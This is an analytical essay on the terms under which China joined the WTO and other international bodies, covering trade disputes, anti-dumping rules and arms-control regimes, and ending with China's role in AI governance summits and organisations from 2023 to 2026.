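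Membership also let China bring legal complaints against other members. A panel of three experts hears each case, and the losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. Until 2019, a member could not escape a ruling by refusing to accept it. That changed when American objections to new appointments left the Appellate Body with too few judges to hear appeals.

Two of China's complaints weakened the rules on state companies. The United States had imposed duties on Chinese exports, arguing that state-owned suppliers had sold to the exporters too cheaply. Under the WTO's subsidies agreement, a company's help counts as a subsidy if the company is a "public body". WTO judges held that state ownership alone does not make a company a public body. An importing country must also show that the company acts for the government, and Chinese state companies seldom publish evidence of this.

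### Export taxes in court

The ban on export taxes led to the clearest test of China's special terms. In 2009 the United States, the EU and Mexico complained that China was taxing and limiting exports of several industrial raw materials. Export taxes and quotas help local manufacturers by keeping a material cheap at home while making it scarcer and more expensive abroad.

China replied that mining damaged health and used up resources that could not be replaced. Article XX of the GATT allows members to break GATT rules for such reasons, under certain conditions. The parties disputed whether China could use this defence for breaking its accession protocol rather than the GATT.

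WTO judges had once let China invoke Article XX, in a case about its restrictions on importing books and films. That case concerned the right to trade under section 5, which begins "without prejudice to China's right to regulate trade". Section 11, on export taxes, has no such words, so the Appellate Body ruled in January 2012 that China could not use Article XX to defend those taxes. According to the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, the panel that first heard the export tax case had acknowledged that this put China in a different position from most members.

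Rare earths, a group of metals used in phones and other electronics, raised the same issue. China had 37 per cent of the world's deposits but more than 95 per cent of production in 2010, according to ASIL's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*, a legal commentary. China had set an export quota of just over 30,000 tons a year and was cutting it further. Japan, the EU and the United States complained, and in March 2014 the panel found against China.

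The GATT itself restricts export quotas, so China could try to defend its quotas under the GATT's exception for conservation. The defence failed because China had not imposed a similar limit on its own manufacturers, and the panel concluded that the quotas reserved supplies for them. The export taxes violated only China's accession protocol, so China could not use the GATT's exceptions to defend them. The panel still examined China's argument that the taxes protected health, but rejected it because they raised prices abroad and not in China, so they gave nobody there a reason to mine less.

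One of the three panellists agreed with the result but disagreed about the exceptions, arguing that China kept the right to use them unless it had "explicitly" given them up, and that nothing in the protocol clearly did so. That seems the fairer reading, since negotiators probably did not mean to let China justify a quota on health grounds but never a tax. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's decision in August 2014 (Trujillo 2015, *China—Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten, and Molybdenum*).

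The special rule probably did not change the outcome of the rare earths case, because the panel would have rejected China's defence anyway. The rule could matter if China taxed exports of a mineral and limited its own factories equally. China would still be breaking its protocol, whereas most other members could impose the same tax without justifying it.

China announced four days after the appeal ruling that it would change its restrictions to comply, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. By then other countries had started to redevelop their own mines and prices were well below their 2011 peak, so the ruling came too late to help many of the manufacturers that had paid the high prices. The United States and the EU complained about Chinese export duties on other raw materials in 2016.

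### The clause that expired in 2016

China had accepted the non-market method in dumping cases on the understanding that it would not be permanent. Section 15 allows an importing country to use either Chinese prices or another method, and then gives two rules for choosing between them:

1. If the producers clearly show that market conditions prevail in their industry, the importing country must use Chinese prices.
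2. If they cannot show this, it may use another method.

The section also provides that the second rule expires "in any event" 15 years after accession, on 11 December 2016. It does not specify what happens after that.

Beijing took the expiry to mean that importing countries now had to use Chinese prices, as they would for any other member. In its view, only the second rule had allowed them to do otherwise. But the first rule is still in force, and it still requires producers to prove something. That requirement would be pointless if importing countries had to use Chinese prices whatever the producers proved. China could answer that an expiry date would be equally pointless if it changed nothing. Both readings leave some of the words without a purpose, which suggests that the negotiators had not agreed on what should happen after the expiry.

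On 12 December 2016, the day after the deadline, China opened a WTO case against the EU, which was still comparing Chinese export prices with prices in other countries. The WTO set up a panel in April 2017. China lost an unpublished interim ruling in 2019, according to antidumping.vn's *China lets WTO dispute against EU lapse after losing interim ruling* (2020). The panel suspended its work that June at China's request. Nobody revived the case within the 12 months allowed, so it lapsed on 15 June 2020, according to a WTO Secretariat note quoted in Business Insider India's *China loses WTO dispute against EU for market economy status* (2020).

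Newspapers described this as a defeat for China, and in practice it was, but the legal question is still open because the panel never issued a final report. China may have preferred that to a published ruling that every importing country could cite.

A Chinese victory might not have changed much, because importing countries were already finding other methods. While the case was still going on, the EU replaced the method China had challenged. Australia and others have relied on an older WTO rule that lets them set aside domestic prices when a "particular market situation" makes those prices unsuitable for comparison. This rule can apply to any exporting country and has no end date.

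Anti-dumping cases have been a large and lasting burden on China's exporters. Between 1995 and 2020 other countries opened 1,478 anti-dumping investigations into Chinese goods, 23 per cent of the world total. Not all of them used the non-market method, and a country that exports so much would have faced many investigations even without it.

### Did China keep its promises?

Chinese scholars and officials defend China's record by counting what it has done. Gao and colleagues cite official figures that the central government reviewed and revised more than 2,300 national laws and regulations to fit WTO rules, along with 190,000 local ones. By August 2021, China had sent the WTO 3,695 notices of its trade measures. These numbers show a large administrative effort, and the tariff record shows that China kept its most measurable commitments.

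China's record on reporting subsidies is weaker. It was supposed to report them to the WTO regularly, but it filed its first report in April 2006 and its second more than five years later. Neither included local government subsidies, which China first reported in July 2016, when it listed 100 local programmes for 2001 to 2014. Its 2019 report listed 420 for 2017 and 2018 alone. The early reports had evidently left out a great deal, so foreign companies could not have known the full extent of the subsidies their Chinese competitors received.

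China has also not joined the WTO's separate agreement on government purchasing, although it said in 2001 that it intended to. Mavroidis and Sapir think it has held back because many state enterprises would lose a protected market.

The US government reports to Congress every year on China's compliance. In the report for 2024, Katherine Tai, then the US trade representative, said that China "still embraces a state-directed, non-market approach" after 23 years of membership (USTR, 2025). USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) lists concerns ranging from industrial plans and technology transfer to translations, where China had already fallen behind in 2002.

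One of these reports, as quoted by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, attributes the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led economic system rather than to its periodic breaches of WTO rules. If so, full compliance would leave most of the American complaint in place, because the rules do not prohibit most of what Washington objects to.

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) has in turn published an annual report on American compliance since 2023. In the 2025 edition, it accused Washington of "trade bullying" and of double standards on industrial policy. Neither government is a neutral judge of the other, but the ministry has a point about tariffs. Mavroidis and Sapir, who also criticise China, say the duties the United States imposed on Chinese goods in 2018 went beyond what WTO rules allow.

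China's delegation marked the 25th anniversary of the country's entry with a meeting at the WTO in November 2026. Jiao (2026) reported in *中国加入世贸组织25周年高级别对话会在日内瓦举行*, for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that WTO director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala praised China there as a model for other developing members. A director-general needs the support of every large member and would be unlikely to list China's failures at such an event. Even so, a Canadian economist at the meeting suggested that WTO reform should start with greater transparency.

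### Developing-country benefits

WTO agreements contain about 150 provisions that favour developing countries, for example by giving them longer to comply, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*. Members decide for themselves whether they count as developing countries. The United States had long objected that China, the world's second-largest economy, could still claim these benefits.

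According to Xinhua's *Li* (2025), Premier Li Qiang announced on 23 September 2025 that China would not seek any "new" special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, and called China a "responsible major developing country". China therefore kept its existing benefits and its status as a developing country. Fortune (2025) overstated the change when it reported that China would "no longer claim" developing-country benefits.

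China gave up little at the time by promising not to seek new special and differential treatment, partly because it had already given up many of the existing benefits in 2001. For example, it had to end export subsidies on the day it joined, while other developing countries could take until 2003, and it accepted a lower limit on farm subsidies than they have. China could end up giving up more if members agree on new rules with generous exemptions for developing countries. The promise also removed an obstacle to American cooperation on WTO reform. Okonjo-Iweala called it a "pivotal moment", according to CGTN's *WTO welcomes China's announcement of not seeking new special and differential treatment* (2025).

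### Too harsh, or not enough?

Some critics say the 2001 terms discriminated against China, and others say the terms failed to deal with its economic system. These complaints seem to contradict each other.

Qin argues that China's terms were discriminatory. She found no explanation in the hundreds of pages of accession documents of why China needed its own rules. She accepts that the promises on market prices had an obvious reason, since the WTO assumes that its members have market economies. But many developing countries had unclear laws and weak courts, and only China had to promise translations and a right of appeal in every case. The investment promises were not needed to make any WTO rule work. She concludes that members demanded more from China because it was a large and attractive market, and that rules aimed at one country undermine a system that is supposed to treat its members alike.

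The old GATT had already made special arrangements for Poland, Hungary and Romania, which had planned economies. Qin regards such arrangements as a bad practice that the WTO should have abandoned. Her objection is strongest against section 16, which let members restrict Chinese goods even if they were not dumped or subsidised. It is weaker against section 15, because comparing prices makes little sense if the state sets them, although this defence of section 15 became less convincing as the market set more Chinese prices.

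Mavroidis and Sapir explain why the same terms did too little. In their account, the British and Americans who designed the GATT assumed that private companies would do most of the trading and that courts would enforce contracts, and saw no need to write this down. Later members with different systems either were small, like Hungary, or came to accept the assumption, like Japan. China was the first large member determined to keep a strong state role in its economy, and the WTO had few written rules that addressed this.

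The protocol included a promise that Beijing would not influence the commercial decisions of state companies. Mavroidis and Sapir point out that by 2019 no member had brought a case under this rule. A complainant would have to prove that officials had influenced a particular purchase or sale, which is difficult because officials can do that by telephone. WTO judges had also interpreted a similar GATT rule narrowly, holding that a state trading company complies if it does not discriminate between suppliers, even if its decisions are not commercial.

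Technology transfer is difficult for the same reason. China promised not to demand technology in return for approving an investment. But foreign companies could enter some industries only through a joint venture, and the Chinese partner could ask for technology as a condition of the deal. Because this is formally a contract between two companies, the foreign company would need to show that the government was behind the request. It might not want to accuse a government whose approval it still needed.

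Both complaints are therefore partly right, because they concern different clauses. The harsh terms were easy to use, since an importing country could apply section 15 through its own officials without asking the WTO first, and anyone could find a published export tax. The promises about state influence were harder to enforce because only Beijing and its companies had the necessary evidence. Chinese exports faced heavy dumping duties, and the other members still did not get the separation of state and business that many of them had expected.

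Some American officials have since concluded that letting China in was a mistake. In its trade agenda for 2026, the administration blames China's entry for job losses in the United States, according to World Trade Scanner's *USTR Unveils Trump's 2026 Trade Agenda Focused on 'Managed' US-China Trade*. A commission that advises Congress marked the anniversary by stating that "years of engagement and pressure failed to change Beijing's approach". *Shanghai signs deals, Washington signs sanctions* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied that China's imports had grown by 23.6 per cent in the first ten months of 2026, faster than its exports. The figure is relevant to the commission's accusation of protectionism, but ten months of rising imports do not show how many barriers remain.

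Whether admitting China was a mistake depends on what would have happened otherwise. China was already a large exporter before it joined, and the United States was charging it normal tariffs. Keeping it out would not have stopped that trade unless Congress had also raised tariffs, which it had declined to do every year, even after 1989. Other members would have had no tariff cuts from China and no right to sue it over rare earths. But Chinese exports might have grown more slowly if companies had still worried about the annual review of its tariff status, so membership probably contributed to some of the job losses.

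A more persuasive criticism is that members gave up a threat they could renew each year in exchange for promises that were hard to enforce. Better drafting might have helped, for example by requiring state companies to publish their accounts and their dealings with the government, which would have given complainants evidence to cite. But China might not have accepted such terms, since its negotiators had already resisted American demands on telecommunications and fertiliser that affected powerful ministries.

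Officials and scholars disagree about what to do now. Mavroidis and Sapir quote the American ambassador to the WTO, who said in 2018 that members must deal with China's economic system "either within the WTO or outside the WTO". They contrast this view with that of the economist Dani Rodrik, who thinks trade rules should leave countries free to choose their own economic model and is not troubled that China breaks some of them. They reject both positions and propose writing the GATT's unstated assumptions into new rules that would bind every member. This would meet Qin's objection to rules for one country, but it would need China's agreement, which other members can no longer make a condition of entry.

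## Why the price of entry differed from case to case

China conceded almost nothing for its seat in the UN, but to join the WTO it accepted rules that bound no other member. The table compares these two cases with four others, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, which has never admitted China.

| Institution | Entry rule | Who could block | China's outside option | Main demand | Main concession | Taiwan |
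|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1971 | Assembly vote on who represents China | Just over a third of votes cast, until the two-thirds requirement fell | Good and improving | China's only seat, with its Security Council veto | None beyond a member's ordinary duties | Removed from the whole UN system |
| IAEA, 1983 | Board approval, then a vote of all members | No single state | Fair: it had the bomb but wanted foreign reactors | None before entry | A promise to "take account of" safeguards on exports | Inspections continue on a "non-governmental" footing |
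| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Open to all; a 1967 cutoff decides status | Nobody | Good until France decided to join | None | Safeguards on nuclear exports | IAEA inspections there continue |
| Test ban, 1996 | Text negotiated by consensus, then open to all | Any negotiating state, until the text went to the UN | Poor: it would have been alone in testing | Inspections only with two-thirds of the council | An end to nuclear tests | Took no part |
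| Missile group, applied 2004 | Consensus of members | Any of 34 members | Good: it could apply the rules from outside | An end to US sanctions, later a seat | Limits on missile exports | China linked its promises to US arms sales to Taiwan |
| WTO, 2001 | Negotiated terms; two-thirds vote on paper | In practice the United States; others could delay | Workable but insecure | A founder's status, then developing-country terms | Market opening and special rules for China alone | Joined separately, just after China |

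### Who could say no

China conceded least where no single government could block its entry. This was true of the UN once the two-thirds requirement had been dropped, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any member of the Missile Technology Control Regime could block China's entry, and so in practice could the United States at the WTO. In both cases China spent more than a decade making promises. In the test-ban talks China had its own veto and used it to make inspections harder to approve.

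The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not fit this pattern. Each of its 40 members had a veto in 2004, yet they admitted China about four months after it applied. A veto leads to tougher entry terms only if the member holding it wants something from the applicant or would rather keep it out, and most of these members wanted China bound by their rules.

Governments also had some choice about which rule applied. The Food and Agriculture Organization and the GATT, for example, treated the Republic of China's withdrawals differently. Governments that stood to gain from a negotiation tended to interpret the rules as requiring one.

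Even under a single rule, the terms of entry could become harder, as they did when the WTO succeeded the GATT. Scott and Wilkinson (2011), in *China and the WTO*, draw on the political scientist Robert Keohane's argument that an institution's founders need some lasting advantage, or latecomers could enjoy the results without having done the work. In their account, the trade system's founders protected this advantage partly by making entry harder as threats to the advantage grew. The biggest change came during the Uruguay Round, the negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO.

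China applied just before the Uruguay Round began and joined under the stricter system that the round produced, so its terms were tougher partly because requirements had risen for every applicant. That rise cannot explain the whole difference, because nearly all the other governments that joined in those years signed short, standard protocols.

### What members could withhold

The permanent seat on the Security Council was probably the most valuable thing China obtained from any of these institutions, and China conceded the least for it. Members can demand concessions only in return for something they can withhold, and they could not withhold the seat. Members of the missile group could exclude China for as long as they liked, but exclusion denied China only a vote and some confidential information, both of which it could do without.

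WTO members could withhold secure access to their markets, which was valuable to China. Close to 90 per cent of China's trade was with them, according to Harris, so joining would make nearly all of it more secure at once. China had also come to prefer the predictability of multilateral rules after its experience with the Multifibre Arrangement, a system of textile quotas it joined in 1984, even though it was strong enough to bargain well with one country at a time.

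The test ban is much harder to explain this way. A country that stayed out could have kept testing while others held back, so the treaty's members had little to withhold from it except their approval. China nevertheless accepted a tighter limit on its own weapons than in any of the other five cases.

### American pressure

Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, argues in detail that American policy was the main cause of change in China's nuclear and missile exports between 1980 and 2001. He finds that Washington only accelerated or broadened most of the changes. Without Washington, however, China probably would not have limited its missile exports or made promises that went beyond any treaty, such as ending nuclear cooperation with Iran. Beijing also complied least reliably with these commitments.

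The United States used similar sanctions and inducements to curb China's nuclear and missile exports, but had much less success with missiles. Medeiros attributes the difference mainly to the beliefs of Chinese officials, who had come to accept that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China. Few of them thought that the missile group's guidelines were an international norm, or that missiles belonged in the same class as nuclear weapons.

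How China took on the rules may have contributed to this. The nuclear rules came from a treaty that most states had joined and that gave China a privileged status, while the missile rules came from a group that did not include China and reached Beijing through arguments with Washington. Chinese officials came to treat their missile promises as political favours that depended on good relations with the United States. When Washington pressed ahead with missile defences, China went back on some of them.

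American pressure explains less about the other entries. Washington tried for two decades to keep Beijing out of the UN and failed. It welcomed China into the IAEA, and in the test-ban talks it gave way to China on the number of votes needed for an inspection. It set most of the terms of entry only at the WTO. Medeiros studied two subjects on which the United States was more active than any other government, which may make American influence look more general than it was.

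### Reformers who wanted to be bound

Some of what foreigners saw as Chinese concessions at the WTO looked like benefits to Chinese officials who favoured joining. Harris reproduces a list of nine gains that officials expected from GATT membership, including better access to foreign markets, more competitive Chinese industry and a more transparent economy. Many administrators also welcomed foreign pressure to make the currency freely convertible.

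China accepted demanding terms for a fairly modest improvement in its tariff treatment, partly because some of those terms helped reformers at home. Reformers could use a duty to publish trade rules, or a right for every company to import and export, against ministries that opposed reform. Other terms, such as a special safeguard against Chinese goods, reformed nothing in China and were purely concessions.

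The reformers may also have limited their successors' choices. Scott and Wilkinson, who interviewed trade diplomats in Geneva in 2011, conclude that the concessions left China little room to manoeuvre in the next round of world trade talks. They also think the terms made it harder for China to rely less on exports and more on spending at home.

The same explanation works for the IMF and the World Bank, whose money and advice Deng wanted for his reforms. It does not explain the UN case, because China had no comparable reform programme in 1971. On missiles, the domestic group with the most at stake was an industry that wanted to keep exporting. In the test-ban talks, diplomats looked for a compromise, while the army and the weapons laboratories stood to lose from a ban.

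### Reputation and the diplomats

Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, argues that Chinese diplomats helped to limit their own country's weapons because regular contact with foreign colleagues had changed them. Studying China's part in security institutions from 1980 to 2000, he looks for cooperation that did not increase China's power and that nobody had paid for or forced. He attributes this cooperation to socialisation, which he divides into mimicking, social influence and persuasion. His evidence includes more than 120 interviews with Chinese and foreign practitioners, according to Ambrosetti (2010), a French review of the book.

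Mimicking means copying others because a newcomer does not yet know the rules and imitation is safest. After China joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, its foreign ministry had to prepare papers and positions at the same pace as everyone else. It copied other delegations' procedures, trained specialists and began to argue in technical terms instead of making speeches. As the talks became more complicated, these specialists took the lead in coordinating policy, often in competition with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. By then, the careers of many Chinese officials depended on China staying involved.

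Social influence means changing one's behaviour to win approval or avoid disapproval, whether or not one's views change. The nuclear test ban is Johnston's main example. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and some of its critics were developing countries whose good opinion it wanted. Gill and Medeiros describe protests at Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and a UN resolution against testing that China felt obliged to oppose. When Beijing announced its moratorium that July, it said it was partly answering "the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states".

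The rival interpretation is that China adapted tactically. On this view, its leaders wanted the same things in 1996 as they had ten years earlier and had merely found treaties a better way to get them. They also finished their planned tests before signing.

China also risked losing Japanese funding. Japan suspended its grants to China after a test in May 1995, and some analysts thought China cancelled another test that autumn to avoid further cuts. Japan also considered stopping its loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but did not. After China signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating new loans worth about $5.3 billion.

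Reputation and money are hard to separate here, because Japan cut its aid to express disapproval. Ambrosetti criticises Johnston by arguing that a good reputation brings a government material resources and that powerful states help to organise the disapproval others feel. The objection is fair, but Kazakhstan and its neighbours had no comparable aid to withdraw, and Jiang Zemin still gave their complaints a conciliatory reply. Reputation probably made it hard for China to continue testing once it was the only country doing so.

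In 1996 China accepted new landmine rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which were meant to make mines less dangerous to civilians, but it refused to sign the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which banned anti-personnel mines altogether. Johnston discusses the Ottawa treaty and foreign criticism of China's human-rights record as cases in which disapproval did not work. In Ambrosetti's view, pressure over the Ottawa treaty was weak because campaigners had promoted it outside the forums where governments normally negotiate. That supports the idea that diplomats respond mainly to critics they regard as colleagues. However, a total ban would also have burdened the army more than redesigning its mines, so China could have made the same choices simply by weighing its military interests.

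Persuasion, in which officials come to believe something new, is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. Johnston argues that Chinese officials in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for South-East Asian states and other powers in the region, became convinced that cooperation could make the region safer. Ambrosetti notes that this argument relies partly on official statements and press coverage, and that the forum was also useful to a government that wanted to resist American pressure. In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) interprets China's conduct more generally as strategic and argues that its first aim was to blunt the American-led order.

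China's actions are often compatible with both views. In August 1995 the forum called on its members to publish annual statements of defence policy, and about three months later China issued its first white paper on arms control. Gill and Medeiros found that most of the information in it was already public. China also reported its arms imports and exports to a UN register for several years, but despite any habits its diplomats had acquired, it stopped when the United States listed military sales to Taiwan there.

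Foot stresses that Johnston's book is about individuals and groups, who can behave more cooperatively without changing their minds. Johnston's theory therefore does not require the Chinese state to have changed its beliefs. Diplomats may have favoured signing a treaty because they cared about their standing in Geneva, while leaders in Beijing may have favoured it because they cared about Japanese loans and relations with Washington.

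The theory suggests that a large membership can be an advantage. Many governments are harder to satisfy than a few, as the missile group and the WTO showed, but they are also a larger audience. China could more easily have ignored four other nuclear powers than most of the General Assembly. Johnston made a related point in an earlier article that questioned standard ideas about the best size for a cooperating group.

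Reputation also helps to explain why China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after France had decided to. It explains little about the WTO, where members obtained tariff cuts by bargaining. Other participants were also under pressure to adapt, and Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, criticises Johnston for ignoring how they changed. In the test-ban talks, China accepted American satellite evidence and the United States accepted China's 30 votes.

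### Outside options and being needed

*Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (Kastner, Pearson and Rector 2016) explains China's behaviour by its situation rather than its beliefs. Two factors matter, namely how good China's alternatives to an institution are and whether others think the institution can succeed without it. A rising power with poor alternatives invests, meaning it helps maintain the institution. If it has good alternatives, it holds out for concessions when others need it. When others can manage without it, it accepts the existing arrangements and leaves more established states to maintain them.

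Kastner and colleagues apply this to North Korea's nuclear programme and to financial regulation. Their book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism*, adds Central Asia and climate change. It describes China as moving from acceptance to holding out in global finance and, in climate negotiations, from holding out to investment. A theory based only on China's character could not easily explain why it moved in opposite directions.

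The theory fits the UN well. By 1971 China could manage outside the UN, most members thought they needed China, and China refused to compromise. The theory also fits China's long absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect without it. It partly fits the test ban, where other governments needed China's signature and China held out over inspections. But being the only country still testing was a poor alternative to joining, which under the theory should have led China to invest. China later became one of the largest contributors to the monitoring system but did not ratify the treaty.

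The theory does not explain the WTO case well. China conceded more to join the WTO than in any other case. The theory would predict that China would continue with the existing arrangement and concede little, because the trade system had worked for decades without it and it already enjoyed much of the benefit. But the theory is mainly about who contributes to an institution that already benefits everyone, whereas WTO members could deny China secure access to their markets until it met their terms.

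The missile group is also hard to classify. The book's chapter on nuclear non-proliferation describes China as mostly accepting the rules, but on missiles China traded its cooperation step by step for an end to sanctions and the return of satellite licences. That looks more like holding out, which makes sense because controls on missile sales could not work well if a major supplier ignored them.

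The theory also does not account for Taiwan. China waited twelve years to join the IAEA, though it would have had to give up little to become a member, and in 1971 it threatened to refuse the UN seat if Taipei kept one too. In both cases China put its position on Taiwan ahead of the benefits of membership.

Treating China's outside options as given is also a problem. *China's approach to global economic governance* (Wang and Sampson, 2021) describes China as deliberately combining work in global institutions with bilateral and regional arrangements. Columbia SIPA's *Sino-centric Multilateralism* examines some of the regional forums built around China, including its summits with African and Latin American governments. If China can create its own alternatives, they are partly a result of its strategy as well as a cause of it.

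### What six cases can establish

Six entries are too few to separate these explanations, particularly because several explanations predict the same outcome. At the WTO, the United States could in practice block China, controlled access to a valuable market and pressed hard for concessions, while Chinese reformers wanted outside commitments. Any of these factors might have made the terms of entry more demanding. None of them mattered much at the IAEA. Studying more of China's entries would help only if the factors occurred in different combinations, as at the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where many members held vetoes but China was admitted quickly.

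The cases also affected one another. The UN vote in 1971 led the IAEA's board to recognise Beijing, and Chinese diplomats who had learned from one set of arms-control talks conducted the next.

China became richer and stronger throughout the period, yet it had to concede more to join the WTO than to join the UN. Strength may have helped it bargain, but growth also made it a larger market to open and a more worrying competitor, so existing members could have demanded either more or less as it grew. Comparing China with other countries that joined at the same time, as Qin did with the WTO protocols, is more informative, though none of the others was nearly as large.

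The evidence about Beijing's intentions is thin. Chinese archives on most of these decisions are closed, so historians depend heavily on American records, which show what Americans heard and believed. Johnston interviewed people for his book between 1996 and 2001 and, as Olson notes, kept the interviews anonymous. Medeiros also withheld his Chinese sources' names. That was reasonable given the secrecy around Chinese security policy, but other scholars cannot easily check what these people said. Diplomats and arms-control specialists may also overestimate how much diplomacy and expertise mattered.

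Because the archives are closed, China's limits, like its motives, cannot be established from outside. The final terms show what China agreed to, but not the most it would have conceded. It might have accepted a simple majority for test-ban inspections, or refused to join the WTO if the special safeguard had lasted 20 years instead of 12. Without Chinese records of the negotiators' instructions, outsiders cannot tell how close either bargain came to failing.

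A comparison of the institutions China joined also leaves out those whose terms it decided were not worth accepting. In 1998 China voted against the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and it has never joined the court. It also refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes over the IAEA's immunities. Given these refusals, its agreement to binding rulings on trade was one of its more surprising concessions at the WTO.

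## China and international AI bodies, 2023–2026

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 24 years after it opened for signature, and the world trade system more than fifty years after its founding. It has taken part in international efforts on artificial intelligence almost from the start. China agreed to the first international declaration on the dangers of advanced AI in 2023, and by 2026 it was founding an AI organisation of its own. It remains outside several bodies that the United States and its allies set up in the same years.

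### What China signed and what it declined

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Some British politicians objected to inviting China, but Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, attended. China, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promises cooperation on identifying the risks, but it sets no limits on anyone.

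On the second day of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a smaller group of governments met leading AI companies and agreed that governments should help test new models before release. China, which had joined in the summit's general warning about AI, was not included. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, which promised work on thresholds for severe risk. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed a separate set of safety commitments for developers.

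In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI while the United States and Britain refused, a change from their earlier roles. The statement contained much less about catastrophic risk than earlier summit statements. A year later in New Delhi, China and the United States endorsed a voluntary declaration.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI, known as REAIM. China endorsed the first summit's text, a general call for responsible use, in The Hague in February 2023. It did not endorse the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and China and the United States did not.

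| Date | Text or body | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First military-AI summit, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima principles and code | Outside | Took part |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement | Did not sign | Signed |
| September 2024 | Second military-AI summit, Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
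| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Outside | Founding member |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | Third military-AI summit, A Coruña | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| July 2026 | WAICO agreement | Founder | Outside |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Did not sign | Did not sign |

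China has mostly signed broad texts that require little of it, and has been more reluctant to sign specific ones. But the United States has been hardly more cooperative since 2025, so it would be wrong to read the table as a list of Chinese refusals. None of these declarations is binding, so China's signatures are weak evidence of what it would accept in a treaty.

### Bodies formed without China

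The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. That October it published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies can report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, on how they follow the code. A wider Friends Group, which started in 2024 with 49 countries and regions, supports the process. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the Friends Group.

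The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It lets government bodies that test advanced models compare methods and run joint exercises. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

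China had no single institute that could have joined the network. In February 2025, a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association has not joined the network.

Beijing complains that a few countries in these bodies write rules that others will have to follow. Xu (2025), a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, described both Bletchley and the Hiroshima process as partial and often exclusionary. The criticism fits the Hiroshima process better than Bletchley, where China was present and signed the declaration.

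### The United Nations

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for discussions under the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and for developing countries to have a larger voice. China has since put much diplomatic effort into the UN.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among its more than 120 co-sponsors. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Both passed without a vote.

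In September 2024 UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. The UN General Assembly set out how they work in Resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The panel, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. It summarises evidence and does not recommend particular policies. The meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets governments and others discuss AI governance, but it cannot make rules. Both deal only with civilian AI.

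The United States soon turned against the panel. When the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 states, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American officials said they did not accept that international bodies should govern AI.

The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the dialogue held its first session the same month. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the United States argued at the dialogue that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

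Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks these UN efforts cannot produce binding rules, and points out that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. China therefore gives up fairly little by supporting the UN. It gains standing among developing countries, which hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and accepts no new limits on its own companies.

### From proposal to signature

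Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records that he already had Shanghai in mind for the headquarters. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said the work could start with technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi Jinping presented the proposal to other Asia-Pacific leaders at their summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025.

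No government announced that it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports 29 founding members, including China. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

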